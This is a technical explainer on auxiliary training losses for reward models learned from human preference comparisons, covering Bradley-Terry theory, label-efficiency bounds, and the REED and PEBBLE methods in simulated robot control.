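# Auxiliary losses in reward learning: extra training objectives as inductive bias when human labels are scarce

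## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what an extra loss adds

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers from human judgements how good a piece of behaviour is, so that engineers don't have to write a scoring formula by hand. It usually produces a reward model, a learned function that assigns a number to an action, a stretch of behaviour or a piece of text. These scores stand in for human judgement while another program learns to act. The training data are usually preference labels, which record which of two sequences a labeller prefers. An auxiliary loss is a training objective that researchers add to the one that fits the labels, such as predicting what happens next in a recording. They add it to improve the reward model, hoping that it steers the network towards scoring rules that stay accurate on new inputs, so that fewer labels suffice.

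Labels are the expensive part of reward learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports data sets that range from tens of labels in small studies to millions in the largest. Labels are also noisy. On one instruction-following task that the survey describes, labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, even after screening.

### From clips and responses to a loss

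In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting. At each step it observes a state, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, then takes an action and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the whole series of states and actions from start to finish, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, typically a clip of a second or two that a labeller can watch. The reward model scores each state-action pair in a segment and adds these scores to get the segment's score.

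Kaufmann and colleagues explain two ways to fit text into this scheme. The first treats the prompt plus everything written so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, so each action lengthens the text. The second treats the whole response as a single action with a single score. The best-known language-model systems use the second, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* as learning from segments of length one.

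The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores with labels. Write R(A) for the summed reward of segment A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function of the score difference. It equals one half when the segments tie and climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. The Bradley–Terry loss for a single label is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

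L_pref = −log sigmoid(R(preferred) − R(dispreferred))

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same formula for language models, but replaces the sum with r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. The difference inside the brackets is the margin.

If two segments have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the margin is 1.0, and the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller prefers the first and 1.31 if the labeller prefers the second. The gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude equal to the probability of the choice the labeller did not make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The model therefore learns little from pairs it already ranks with confidence when the labeller agrees. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this procedure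 logistic regression on reward differences. Most of the problems discussed next arise because the loss depends only on those differences.

### What comparisons leave open

If the two segments have three steps each, adding 10 to the reward of every step raises their scores to 32 and 31. The margin is still 1.0, so labels can't be used to distinguish the two reward functions. This is harmless in a task where every episode lasts equally long, because every policy gains the same amount, but it can be disastrous where episodes can end early. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Changing the reward to +1 per step makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy, but leaves the predicted preferences between equal-length segments unchanged.

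When language models are trained on comparisons, both responses answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the loss. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are comparable only between items linked by similar training comparisons. In the classical setting, which has a fixed list of competitors, *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) states that a suitable linear constraint makes the scores unique as long as the graph of compared competitors is connected. But a reward network must also score prompts and responses that appear in no comparison, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that the classical theory does not carry over directly to that case.

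Comparing segments by their total reward also leaves open how that reward is divided among the steps. Step rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 sum to 2.0, and so do 2.0, 0 and 0. Comparisons that overlap in different ways can narrow this down. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how far, assuming unlimited labels from a labeller who errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. If that labeller compares fragments of every possible kind and length, the labels determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If the labeller compares only whole trajectories, the labels are also consistent with rewards changed by potential shaping, which gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(s) to each step, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Along a whole trajectory these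 additions cancel except at the start, so if Φ is equal at all starting states, every total shifts by the same amount. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, so this ambiguity does not harm the final policy.

How much comparisons reveal about the scale of rewards depends on the labeller's errors. Skalse and colleagues show that a labeller who never errs reveals less than one whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, because error rates indicate how far apart two options are. Once a model ranks every labelled pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further (from 0.31 to 0.13 for a margin that grows from 1 to 2), so training on the labels alone inflates the scores without limit.

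This ambiguity remains even with infinite data. It is far larger with few labels, a case Skalse and colleagues leave to future work. A reward network usually has two parts: an encoder, which turns the input into a representation (a list of numbers), and a reward head, often a single linear layer, which turns the representation into a score. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward heads share one language model, and each head has 2,048 trainable parameters. If one such head had to learn from 500 comparisons with the encoder fixed, each comparison would constrain the weights along one direction. The weights could still move in at least 1,548 directions without changing any fitted margin, and those moves could greatly change the scores on new inputs. The paper's ten heads were trained on the same preference data, but their scores differed by more than a constant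 shift.

The same thing happens in larger networks. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of groups of reward models, compared 25 models that had nearly identical accuracy on familiar data. It found that they diverged on unfamiliar data, most of all when their pretraining had started from different random seeds.

The formula itself may misdescribe the labeller, and no choice among well-fitting scores will correct that. Knox and colleagues compare two driving segments, one in which a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the first, but they suspect that most people would favour the second. In their experiments, a model based on regret (how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions) predicted human choices better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that people also hold circular preferences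 and differ from one another. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, without some added restriction, comparison probabilities cannot separate what a labeller values from what the labeller noticed, however large the network or the data set. An extra loss term could supply such a restriction only if it carried information about attention, and most carry information about the environment or the text instead.

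### Choosing among tied solutions

Whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its data equally well is its inductive bias. Every learner has one. It comes from the architecture, from the starting weights, from the optimiser, and from any term that the designer adds to the loss. A regulariser is a penalty that makes some of the tied solutions costlier than others. The plainest is the L2 penalty, which charges for the squared size of the weights; in the example of 500 comparisons it removes every component of the head's weights that the labels do not call for. That settles the tie, though it does so with no knowledge of the task. An auxiliary loss settles it with something learned from data. The literature uses the two words loosely, and in the formula they look alike:

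L_total = L_pref + λ · L_extra

Here λ ≥ 0 is the weight on the extra term, and a designer who adds several terms gives each its own weight. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes the equivalent objective for policies and traces the idea to the "hints" that Suddarth and Kergosien gave in 1990 to networks learning simple logical problems. Some researchers weight the two terms by 1 − α and α instead, as in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025). This is the same objective up to overall scale, with λ = α / (1 − α), so α = 0.2 corresponds to λ = 0.25.

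The extra term can act directly on the scores. One example is a penalty equal to the square of R(A) + R(B). Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 have the same margin as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and so the same Bradley–Terry loss, but the penalty is 9 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The penalty therefore fixes the constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free. A term like this can also have unintended effects. Knox and colleagues note in a footnote that the scale of the rewards expresses the model's confidence in its predictions, so changing that scale may interfere with any other loss that depends on it. They suggest dividing the margin by an adjustable temperature, which changes the confidence without affecting the other terms.

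An auxiliary loss can instead act on the shared representation. A contrastive loss makes the representations of chosen pairs of inputs similar and those of other pairs dissimilar. For example, it might pull the representations of two successful robot grasps together and push that of a failed grasp away. This loss doesn't train the reward head directly, but the encoder has already separated the inputs that the head has to distinguish.

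Alternatively, the designer can attach a second head to the encoder and train it to predict the next state, the action that led from one state to another, or the next token. The designer discards this head after training. During training, the encoder receives the gradient of the preference loss plus λ times the gradient of the prediction loss, while the reward head receives only the preference gradient. The prediction loss can therefore change the scores only by changing the encoder. Prediction needs no human labels, which is useful because an agent may record a million steps while a person judges a few hundred clips, and all of those steps can train the encoder.

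The argument for adding a prediction loss is that predicting the world and learning what people like draw on the same features, such as where the objects are and which of them moved. Roy relays a suggestive result about policies from Mirowski and colleagues, who found in 2016 that an agent learned navigation better when it had to predict depth than when it received a depth map as an extra input. The benefit therefore seems to come from how predicting depth changes the representation. But this inductive bias can be wrong for learning preferences, because a prediction loss gives credit for whatever is predictable. A moving background can dominate the loss, while the small detail that decides a labeller's judgement contributes almost nothing. Roy also describes conflicts between the gradients of the two objectives, and methods that detect a harmful auxiliary task and reduce its weight.

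Researchers applied these losses to policy networks first and later to reward networks. Kaufmann and colleagues list reward networks with self-supervised losses (losses whose targets come from the data itself) from 2020 onwards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on reward models that take in both images and language, describes auxiliary losses as confined to policy networks so far. That is too strong a claim about reward learning in general.

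### Joint, alternating and frozen training

In joint training, every update follows the gradient of the combined loss, so the labels can correct the encoder throughout, and λ sets how much they influence it. In alternating training, the optimiser switches between taking some steps on the extra loss and some on the preference loss. This suits control tasks, where fresh unlabelled trajectories keep arriving between rounds of labelling, and the ratio of steps largely takes over λ's role of balancing the two losses. In the third arrangement, pretraining followed by freezing, the designer trains the encoder on the extra loss alone, then fixes its weights and uses the labels to train only the reward head.

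Freezing the encoder makes the most of a small number of labels, because few parameters remain to be learned. But if the encoder has discarded the feature that labellers care about, no number of labels will recover it. Many systems pretrain the encoder without freezing it. Nearly all language reward models do this, since they start from a network that has already learned to predict text. An extra loss for such a model has to improve a representation that is already rich, which is harder than improving one that starts from random weights.

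### What a claim of label efficiency has to show

Label efficiency is the number of preference labels a method needs to reach a given performance. Testing it requires measuring performance at several label counts with everything else fixed. Suppose a baseline reaches 60% of the best possible return with 200 labels and 80% with 500, and the same network with an extra loss reaches 80% with 200. The extra loss saves 300 labels at the 80% level. If the experimenter had tested only at 500 labels and found 85% with the extra loss and 80% without it, they would know that the extra loss produced a better reward model, but not how many labels it saves or whether it helps when labels are scarce.

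"Everything else" includes the network, the unlabelled data, the number of updates, the method for choosing which pairs to label, and the effort spent on tuning. Tuning is the easiest to overlook. An experimenter who picks λ by its accuracy on a thousand held-out comparisons has used a thousand labels that may not appear in the label count. A fair baseline also keeps the components added for the auxiliary loss and sets λ to zero.

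How performance is measured matters as much as the count. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is easy to measure, but the 25 models in *Helping or Herding?* would have looked interchangeable by that measure on familiar data. A stricter test is to train a policy on the learned reward and then judge the policy. This training risks over-optimisation, in which the policy's score under the learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls, because the policy has found inputs that the reward model overrates. Measuring true quality requires either people or a task whose real reward is known. Many studies use such a task and replace human labellers with a synthetic labeller, a program that answers comparisons from the known reward function.

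The evidence on auxiliary losses comes from mathematical theory, simulated control with synthetic labellers, benchmarks for language reward models, and studies with human labellers. Some comparisons found no gain.

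## Theory: when an extra objective reduces the number of labels needed

The theoretical case for auxiliary losses is a counting argument. When a reward model is trained from random weights, its preference labels are used to find both an encoder and a head. The encoder is much harder to find because it holds nearly all the parameters. But unlabelled recordings, or labels of some other kind, can rule out most encoders by showing that they do badly at an auxiliary task. If one of the remaining encoders suits the preferences, the preference labels are needed only to select it and fit a small head.

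Whether there is any saving depends on that "if". How large it is depends on how many encoders the task rules out.

### What a small head saves

Suppose the encoder is fixed and the reward is linear in its d features. When the number of labels n is much larger than d, standard large-sample theory for logistic regression gives a mean squared error of about d/n for the fitted margins, with each pair weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the true probability that the labeller prefers the first segment. A typical error therefore shrinks as √(d/n). Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, cite Zhu and colleagues (2023) for sample-size bounds on linear rewards learned from comparisons.

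With 8 useful features and 200 labels, √(8/200) = 0.2. With 512 features, reaching 0.2 takes 12,800 labels, since √(512/12,800) = 0.2. Constants aside, the small head needs 64 times fewer labels, which is the ratio of the feature counts. The formula doesn't apply to the large head at 200 labels, because in 512 dimensions some set of weights will almost always rank all 200 pairs correctly, and then no finite weights minimise the loss.

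The factor of 64 is a generous estimate of how much the auxiliary loss reduces the number of labels needed. If most of the 512 features barely vary, or if an L2 penalty keeps their weights small, the large head behaves as though it had fewer features and the saving shrinks.

The 8 features may also leave out something that labellers care about. Suppose the omission adds a squared error of 0.25 to the margins, which no number of labels can remove. Ignoring constants again, the small head's squared error is 8/n + 0.25 and the large head's is 512/n. These are equal at n = 504/0.25, or about 2,000 labels. Below that count, the small head predicts better even though it lacks a feature. Above it, the auxiliary loss makes the reward model worse, and researchers call such harm from an added task negative transfer.

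### Ruling out encoders without preference labels

In 2010, Balcan and Blum generalised the argument for semi-supervised learning, where a learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In their framework, a fixed rule measures how compatible each candidate predictor is with the unlabelled data. For example, it might favour class boundaries that run through regions with few data points. The rule reduces the number of labels needed if the true predictor is compatible and most others are not.

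Garg and Liang (2020), in *Functional Regularization for Representation Learning*, generalised this to rules that the learner itself trains. One example is an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error measures how compatible the encoder is with the data, and the learner trains the decoder that computes it. In their simplest theorem the sets of possible encoders and heads are finite, and some encoder does both tasks perfectly. Write H for the set of encoders, H_aux for those with a small auxiliary loss, and F for the set of heads. To reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

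n ≥ (1/ε) · [ln |F| + ln |H_aux| + ln(2/δ)]

labels, plus enough unlabelled data to identify H_aux. Without the auxiliary task, H replaces H_aux, so the task lowers the bound by ln(|H| / |H_aux|) / ε.

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible encoders, so an auxiliary task must eliminate a very large share of them to save many labels. At ε = 0.1, a task that eliminates half of all encoders saves 7 labels, and one that eliminates 99% of them saves 46. Saving 1,000 labels requires shrinking the set by a factor of about 10⁴³. A reduction that large can be plausible because the number of distinguishable networks grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but a task that any reasonable encoder can solve will save almost no labels.

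A second theorem drops the assumption of perfect solutions and allows infinitely many encoders. The number of labels then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In this version, the encoder that suits the labels does not have to be good at the auxiliary task, as long as few other encoders do equally well or better. An auto-encoder with blurry reconstructions can therefore still save many labels. The designer has to set the weight λ carefully, because training rejects the encoder that suits the labels if λ is too large and rejects hardly any encoders if it is too small. A third theorem extends the result to unlabelled data from a different source, such as general text for a reward model that will score medical answers, provided that one encoder works for both.

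Garg and Liang also give a small example in which the same auxiliary task succeeds or fails depending on the data. The label is the sum of all the input's coordinates, and the auxiliary task is to predict the first coordinate from the others. If the coordinates are independent, the others contain no information about the first, and the encoder learns nothing useful. If the coordinates are all equal, a single number is enough to solve the auxiliary task and determine the label.

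They tested the theory on synthetic inputs with 100 dimensions, where the label depended on the 30 directions in which the inputs varied most. An auto-encoder suits this task because it keeps those directions. With the auxiliary loss, 500 labels gave the same error as 10,000 without it. This 20-fold reduction is partly an effect of optimisation. The network without the auxiliary loss stopped improving at about 2,000 labels, and they suggest that the extra loss made the training problem easier to solve. If the label had depended on the directions of least variation, the same auto-encoder would have discarded the information that determined the label.

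These bounds count every encoder that training could return, which usually makes them far too pessimistic for deep networks. Garg and Liang argue that this is less of a problem once an auxiliary task has restricted the set of encoders, but they leave a thorough investigation to later work. Other bounds replace the count with a distance from a prior guess, as in the PAC-Bayes bound for one variational reward model. Neither kind of bound reliably predicts how many labels are needed, but both are better guides to whether an extra objective raises or lowers that number.

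### Sharing an encoder between tasks

Labels from other tasks can narrow the choice of encoder too. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, supposes that a learner faces an environment of related tasks, which he models as a probability distribution that generates them. In character recognition, for instance, telling A from all other characters is one task and telling B from all others is another, and a preprocessing step that removes small rotations helps with both. The learner draws n tasks with m examples of each, and looks for one encoder on which every task has a good head. For a network with k features and W encoder weights, the number of examples per task that suffices grows, at fixed accuracy, as

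m ∝ k + W/n

If k = 8 and W = 100,000, a single task needs 100,008 examples, up to a constant factor, while ten tasks need 10,008 each and a thousand need 108 each. A new task from the same environment then needs only about 8, up to the same constant, because the encoder has already been learned. If the encoder is fixed from the start, W is zero and adding tasks does not reduce the number of examples each one needs. Training on n tasks can therefore reduce the examples needed per task by anywhere from nothing to a factor of almost n.

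These are upper bounds, so a single task could also need fewer examples than its bound implies. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, an earlier paper in the same line of work (posted online in 2019), warns that without a matching lower bound, we can't conclude that learning tasks together needs fewer examples. Baxter later provided such a bound for networks with Boolean features.

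Reward learning fits this setting only loosely. The guarantee for new tasks requires the number of training tasks to grow in proportion to W, whereas designers usually add one or two auxiliary losses. Predicting the next state amounts to several tasks, one for each coordinate, but designers don't draw those tasks and the preference task at random from a common pool. For a fixed set of tasks, the bound on m still holds, but it limits only their average error. If ten tasks have an average error of 0.05, the preference task could have an error of 0.5 while the other nine have none.

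### Why predicting part of a recording can reveal a judgement

The results so far assume that some encoder serves both prediction and human judgement, without explaining why the two tasks should need the same one. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which they need the same encoder.

Suppose a robot tries to grasp and lift an object. Let X₁ be the first half of the recording, X₂ the object's final height, and Y whether the grasp succeeded. Assume that the final height averages 30 cm after a success and 0 cm after a failure, and that X₁ provides no information about the height beyond what it provides about Y. The best prediction of the height is then 30 cm times the probability of success given X₁. A network that predicts 21 cm has in effect estimated a 70% chance of success, even though it was trained without success labels. A linear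 head can recover that probability by dividing the prediction by 30.

The general proof takes one line. If X₁ and X₂ are independent once Y is known, then

E[X₂ | X₁] = Σ_y P(Y = y | X₁) · E[X₂ | Y = y]

If the averages E[X₂ | Y = y] are linearly independent across the k classes, a linear map recovers all the class probabilities from the prediction. Lee and colleagues show that the excess error of linear regression on the prediction then falls roughly as k/n, however complicated the relation between X₁ and Y is. This assumes enough unlabelled data to learn the prediction perfectly.

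Their theorem covers regression on observed labels, so the k/n rate does not carry over directly to comparisons. The result about features still applies, so if the expected reward depends on X₁ only through the class probabilities, it is linear in the learned features, and comparisons are needed only to fit a small head.

The condition can fail in two ways. First, if heavy objects rise less far and the first half of the recording shows how heavy the object is, the predicted height reflects weight as well as success. Second, the designer might choose a target unrelated to the judgement, such as the colour of the floor, whose average is the same after successes and failures. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that exact conditional independence is rare in practice. Their main result allows for additional hidden variables, such as the object's weight, and for approximate independence, with an error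 bound that grows in proportion to the remaining dependence.

### When the labels cannot choose between two features

More labels do not always help, as a second example shows. A robot must push a block to a target. Let b be the fraction of the distance that the block has covered and g the fraction that the gripper has covered. People care only about the block, so the true reward is b. But in every labelled clip the gripper stays in contact with the block, and b equals g.

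Suppose the reward model is w_b·b + w_g·g. The margin between two labelled clips is (w_b + w_g) times their difference in b, so the labels determine only the sum of the weights. If that sum is 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit every label equally well, and more labels of the same kind would not separate them. An L2 penalty gives (0.5, 0.5). So does gradient descent from zero, because the preference loss always changes both weights by the same amount.

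The choice among the three candidate rewards matters once the robot does something new. In clip A, the robot has pushed the block 0.4 of the way to the target. In clip B, the gripper has missed the block and reached the target without it. The three rewards score these clips as follows.

| Weights (w_b, w_g) | How training arrives at them | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | auxiliary task: predict the block's next position | 0.4 | 0 |
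| (0.5, 0.5) | L2 penalty, or gradient descent from zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | auxiliary task: predict the arm's next joint angles | 0.4 | 1 |

The first and last rows assume that the encoder can keep only one feature and that the unlabelled recordings include many misses, in which b and g differ. An encoder trained to predict the block's position in the next frame must keep b, and the labels then give b a weight of 1. If it is trained to predict the arm's joint angles in the next frame instead, it must keep g and discard b. The reward model still fits every label, but it gives an empty-handed reach the highest score and is further from the true reward than it would be with the L2 penalty.

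Held-out comparisons from the labelled clips would not reveal the mistake, because b equals g in those too. Joint training would not correct it either, because both features fit the preference loss equally well and the auxiliary loss determines which one is used. A few labelled comparisons like A against B would show which feature is correct.

### Margins and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues measure this kind of gap between labelled and new data with a quantity they call connectivity. For two reward functions f and h that the model could represent, they take the mean squared difference between their margins on the kinds of pairs that labellers compare, and divide it by the variance of f − h on the test inputs. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all such f and h. In the block example, the rewards b and g have identical margins on every labelled pair but differ on the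 test clips, so connectivity is zero.

Their error bound contains the reciprocal of the connectivity, so it guarantees nothing when the connectivity is zero. An auxiliary loss can raise connectivity by removing candidate rewards. If only multiples of b remain, no two candidates can agree on all the labelled pairs and disagree elsewhere. Keeping only multiples of g raises connectivity just as well, but the theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and it is among the multiples of b, not those of g.

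The other quantity in their theory is the margin under the true reward. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the margin is smaller than the true margin. If the mean squared error is 0.04, at most 0.04/0.25, or 16%, of pairs can have an error of 0.5 or more. If 90% of test pairs also have a true margin of at least 0.5, the model ranks at least 74% of pairs correctly.

Pukdee and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with 16 items and a known reward. Spacing the true scores evenly, which widened the smallest margins without changing the ranking, improved accuracy most when there were few comparisons. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and sometimes poor even when it was high. Choosing comparisons to maximise connectivity helped only when the true margins were already large.

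They then trained one linear reward head on each of four preference datasets, using 10,000 pairs per dataset and frozen features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four heads on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, which another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
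|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP gave better accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller margins. This fits the theory, since the other two datasets concentrate on safety and have lower connectivity to the test pairs. UltraFeedback gave the best accuracy, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. But PKU-SafeRLHF gave no worse accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. Four datasets are also weak evidence, especially since they differ in labellers and subject matter too, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test set.

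The margins in the table also come from the trained models, but the theorem is about the margins of the true reward. This matters for auxiliary losses that push preferred and dispreferred sequences apart, because they can widen the learned margin without changing the true one.

A single choice contains little information about how strong a preference is. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, propose also recording how long people take to decide, which does carry that information. This adds a new signal from the labeller, which an auxiliary loss on existing recordings cannot do. They motivate the proposal with a proof that a transformer given only choices can fail to predict a new person's preferences even after infinitely many examples. But the proof concerns a one-layer network that can apply only a fixed linear map to a summary of the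 choices. If the feature differences vary in every direction, that summary still determines the person's reward, and a more flexible network could in principle recover it. The case for response times is therefore stronger when examples are few than when they are unlimited, where the paper's word "impossible" overstates the difficulty.

### Which features gradient descent finds

Counting encoders doesn't show how training changes one encoder into another. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, study this for agents that learn a value function, which gives the expected sum of discounted future rewards from each state. Their agents use temporal-difference learning, which moves a state's value towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The value is a sum of learned features weighted by w.

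The gradient that reaches the features is proportional to w. An agent that never meets a reward can predict zero everywhere by shrinking w, after which the features stop changing. Lyle and Rowland then add many prediction heads with random, fixed weights. When there is no reward, and as the number of heads grows, the features after training time t approach

Φ(t) = exp(−t(I − γP)) Φ(0)

where P contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount. A component of the features along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue μ decays at the rate 1 − γμ. With γ = 0.99 and t = 10, a component with μ = 0.95 keeps 55% of its size and one with μ = 0.5 keeps 0.6%. The components that last longest are those that change slowly as the agent moves about, so the features come to reflect which states lie close together in time.

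But all the components eventually shrink to zero. This is representation collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly the same output for every input. Lyle and Rowland prevent it by giving each head a different, randomly generated reward to predict, so that the features converge to a nonzero limit. In tests on Atari games, an agent with such heads generally did well where rewards were sparse, notably in Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved in games with frequent rewards, which they had not expected, although its performance in Seaquest was unstable. The theory covers infinitely many heads with fixed weights. When they trained these weights in a small grid world, a feature first resembled a slowly varying eigenvector, as predicted, but later resembled a rapidly varying one.

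None of this work involved reward models, but two findings suggest parallels. Lyle and Rowland show that a value function trained on complete observed returns, instead of on its own later estimates, moves straight to its target and learns nothing about how states follow one another. Training on preference labels is similar, so a reward model would need an added loss to learn the dynamics. The second parallel is with an agent that receives no rewards, whose loss provides almost no gradient. Once a reward model correctly and confidently ranks its few labelled pairs, the gradient of the preference loss also nearly vanishes, but an auxiliary loss would keep training the encoder.

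*The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a related reason to add predictions. An agent's policy improves in steps, and features fitted too closely to the current policy's values may work poorly for the next policy. The paper's agent learned about the whole sequence of value functions as an auxiliary task, and roughly doubled the standard agent's mean and median performance on Atari games. Reward models face a similar shift, because people label clips from early policies and the model must score the behaviour of later ones. For language reward models, which start from good features, the more common worry is that training on a few labels will distort those features.

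### Which assumptions can be checked

Connectivity is the easiest to estimate. For a linear head, it requires no new labels, only the features of the labelled pairs and of some inputs from the setting where the model will work. In the block example, a designer who compared the labelled clips with the robot's later recordings would see b and g separate. However, the estimate can be uninformative when labels are scarce. The feature differences within 200 pairs span at most 200 of 512 dimensions, so connectivity measured on those pairs alone is zero regardless of the data. The estimate also depends on the encoder. If the encoder has discarded b, its features cannot be used to detect that anything is missing.

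Nobody can count the encoders that an auxiliary task eliminates, but retraining gives some indication. Garg and Liang trained 1,000 models with the auxiliary loss and 1,000 without it, and found that the models trained with it computed similar functions, while the functions computed by the others varied widely. A designer can train a few reward models from different seeds, with and without the extra loss, and check whether the loss makes their scores on unlabelled inputs agree more. Greater agreement would show that the loss has narrowed the choice of encoder, but the models could all be relying on the same wrong feature, such as the gripper.

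Checking whether the encoder has kept the information labellers care about requires labels. The usual test is to freeze the encoder, fit a head on a large set of comparisons, and see whether it performs worse than a network trained end to end. The test is informative only if those comparisons come from the setting where the model will be used.

Conditional independence is harder to verify, since measuring it requires knowing Y, the scarce human judgement. In a simulator with a known reward, a researcher can measure conditional independence exactly. The true margins are also hidden, but repeated labels can estimate them. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the first of two clips, the Bradley–Terry model implies a margin of about 1, though this estimate uses 100 labels on a single pair.

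## Simulated control: learning what happens next while learning the reward

Physics simulators are the easiest place to test whether an auxiliary loss saves labels, because synthetic labellers can answer any number of comparisons.

REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics) is the method with the most detailed tests. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) introduced it in a workshop paper, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) added image inputs and more baselines in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*.

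### PEBBLE, the baseline

REED extends PEBBLE, a 2021 method that alternates between learning a reward and learning a policy. PEBBLE reduces the number of labels needed in two ways. The agent first explores without a reward, which makes the early clips more informative to compare. Whenever new labels change the reward model, PEBBLE also recomputes the rewards of all stored steps, so the policy can keep learning from old experience.

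PEBBLE trains three reward networks on the same labels. Each network takes the raw state and action, joined into one list of numbers, and outputs a reward for that step. PEBBLE samples many pairs of segments and asks the labeller about the ones the networks disagree on most.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that this design leaves out the consequences of actions. The Bradley–Terry loss adds up rewards that the network estimates one step at a time, so training doesn't require the network to represent where an action leads. They suspect that people judge actions by their outcomes. If so, two different actions with similar outcomes should receive similar rewards, and a network that can predict outcomes will need fewer labels to learn this.

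### Predicting the next state's representation

The prediction task comes from self-predictive representations, or SPR, which Schwarzer and colleagues developed in 2020 for agents that learn from little experience. The network predicts the representation of the next state instead of the state itself. For each recorded step it computes:

- z_s = f_s(state) and z_a = f_a(action), from two separate encoders
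- z_sa = f_sa(z_s, z_a), the joint representation of the state and the action
- a prediction of the next state's representation, from a linear layer on z_sa
- the target, which is f_s applied to the next state that actually followed

Small extra layers then compress the prediction and the target into short vectors, ŷ and y. The reward head is another linear layer on z_sa.

The prediction layer is deliberately limited to a linear map, so it can predict well only if z_sa already encodes the prediction target in a form that a linear map can extract. A more powerful layer could learn the dynamics itself from a z_sa that only copied the state and action, and the reward head would gain nothing.

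PEBBLE's network does not represent states by themselves, so REED needs separate encoders. In the workshop paper, Metcalf and colleagues add that the target must not depend on the next action. Otherwise, the reward model would come to depend on the policy that chose that action. For the walker task, the separate encoders increase the parameter count by about 0.007%.

REED comes in two versions with different losses. The distillation version uses the cosine similarity between prediction and target, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

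L_dist = −cos(ŷ, sg(y))

The contrastive version also compares the target with the predictions ŷ_k made for other states in the batch:

L_con = −log [ exp(cos(ŷ, sg(y))/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(ŷ_k, y)/τ) ]

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means treating y as a constant when computing the update. Training can then lower the loss only by moving the prediction towards the target. Without the stop-gradient, it could also move the target towards the prediction, and the two would easily agree if every state had the same representation. The stop-gradient makes this collapse less likely but does not rule it out, because the same encoder produces the target and processes the prediction's input.

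A collapsed encoder has the lowest possible distillation loss, −1, but its contrastive loss stays high because the true match scores no better than the alternatives. The temperature τ controls how finely the contrastive loss separates states. Metcalf and colleagues set it to 0.005, so an increase of 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the exponential by e², or about 7.4. The encoder therefore has to give distinguishable representations even to states that look almost identical.

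### Alternating between all steps and the few labels

REED uses alternating training. Every 20,000 steps for the walker and the cheetah, and at other intervals for other tasks, it goes through the following cycle:

1. It trains the encoders on the prediction loss, using every step recorded so far.
2. It copies the shared weights into the reward model.
3. It chooses the pairs of segments on which the three reward networks disagree most, and the labeller compares them.
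4. It trains the reward model on the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.
5. It recomputes the stored rewards and resumes training the policy.

With a budget of 50 labels, the labeller answers five comparisons in each of ten rounds. Each segment lasts 50 steps, so the labelled segments contain at most 5,000 steps, while the agent has recorded nearly 200,000 by the last round.

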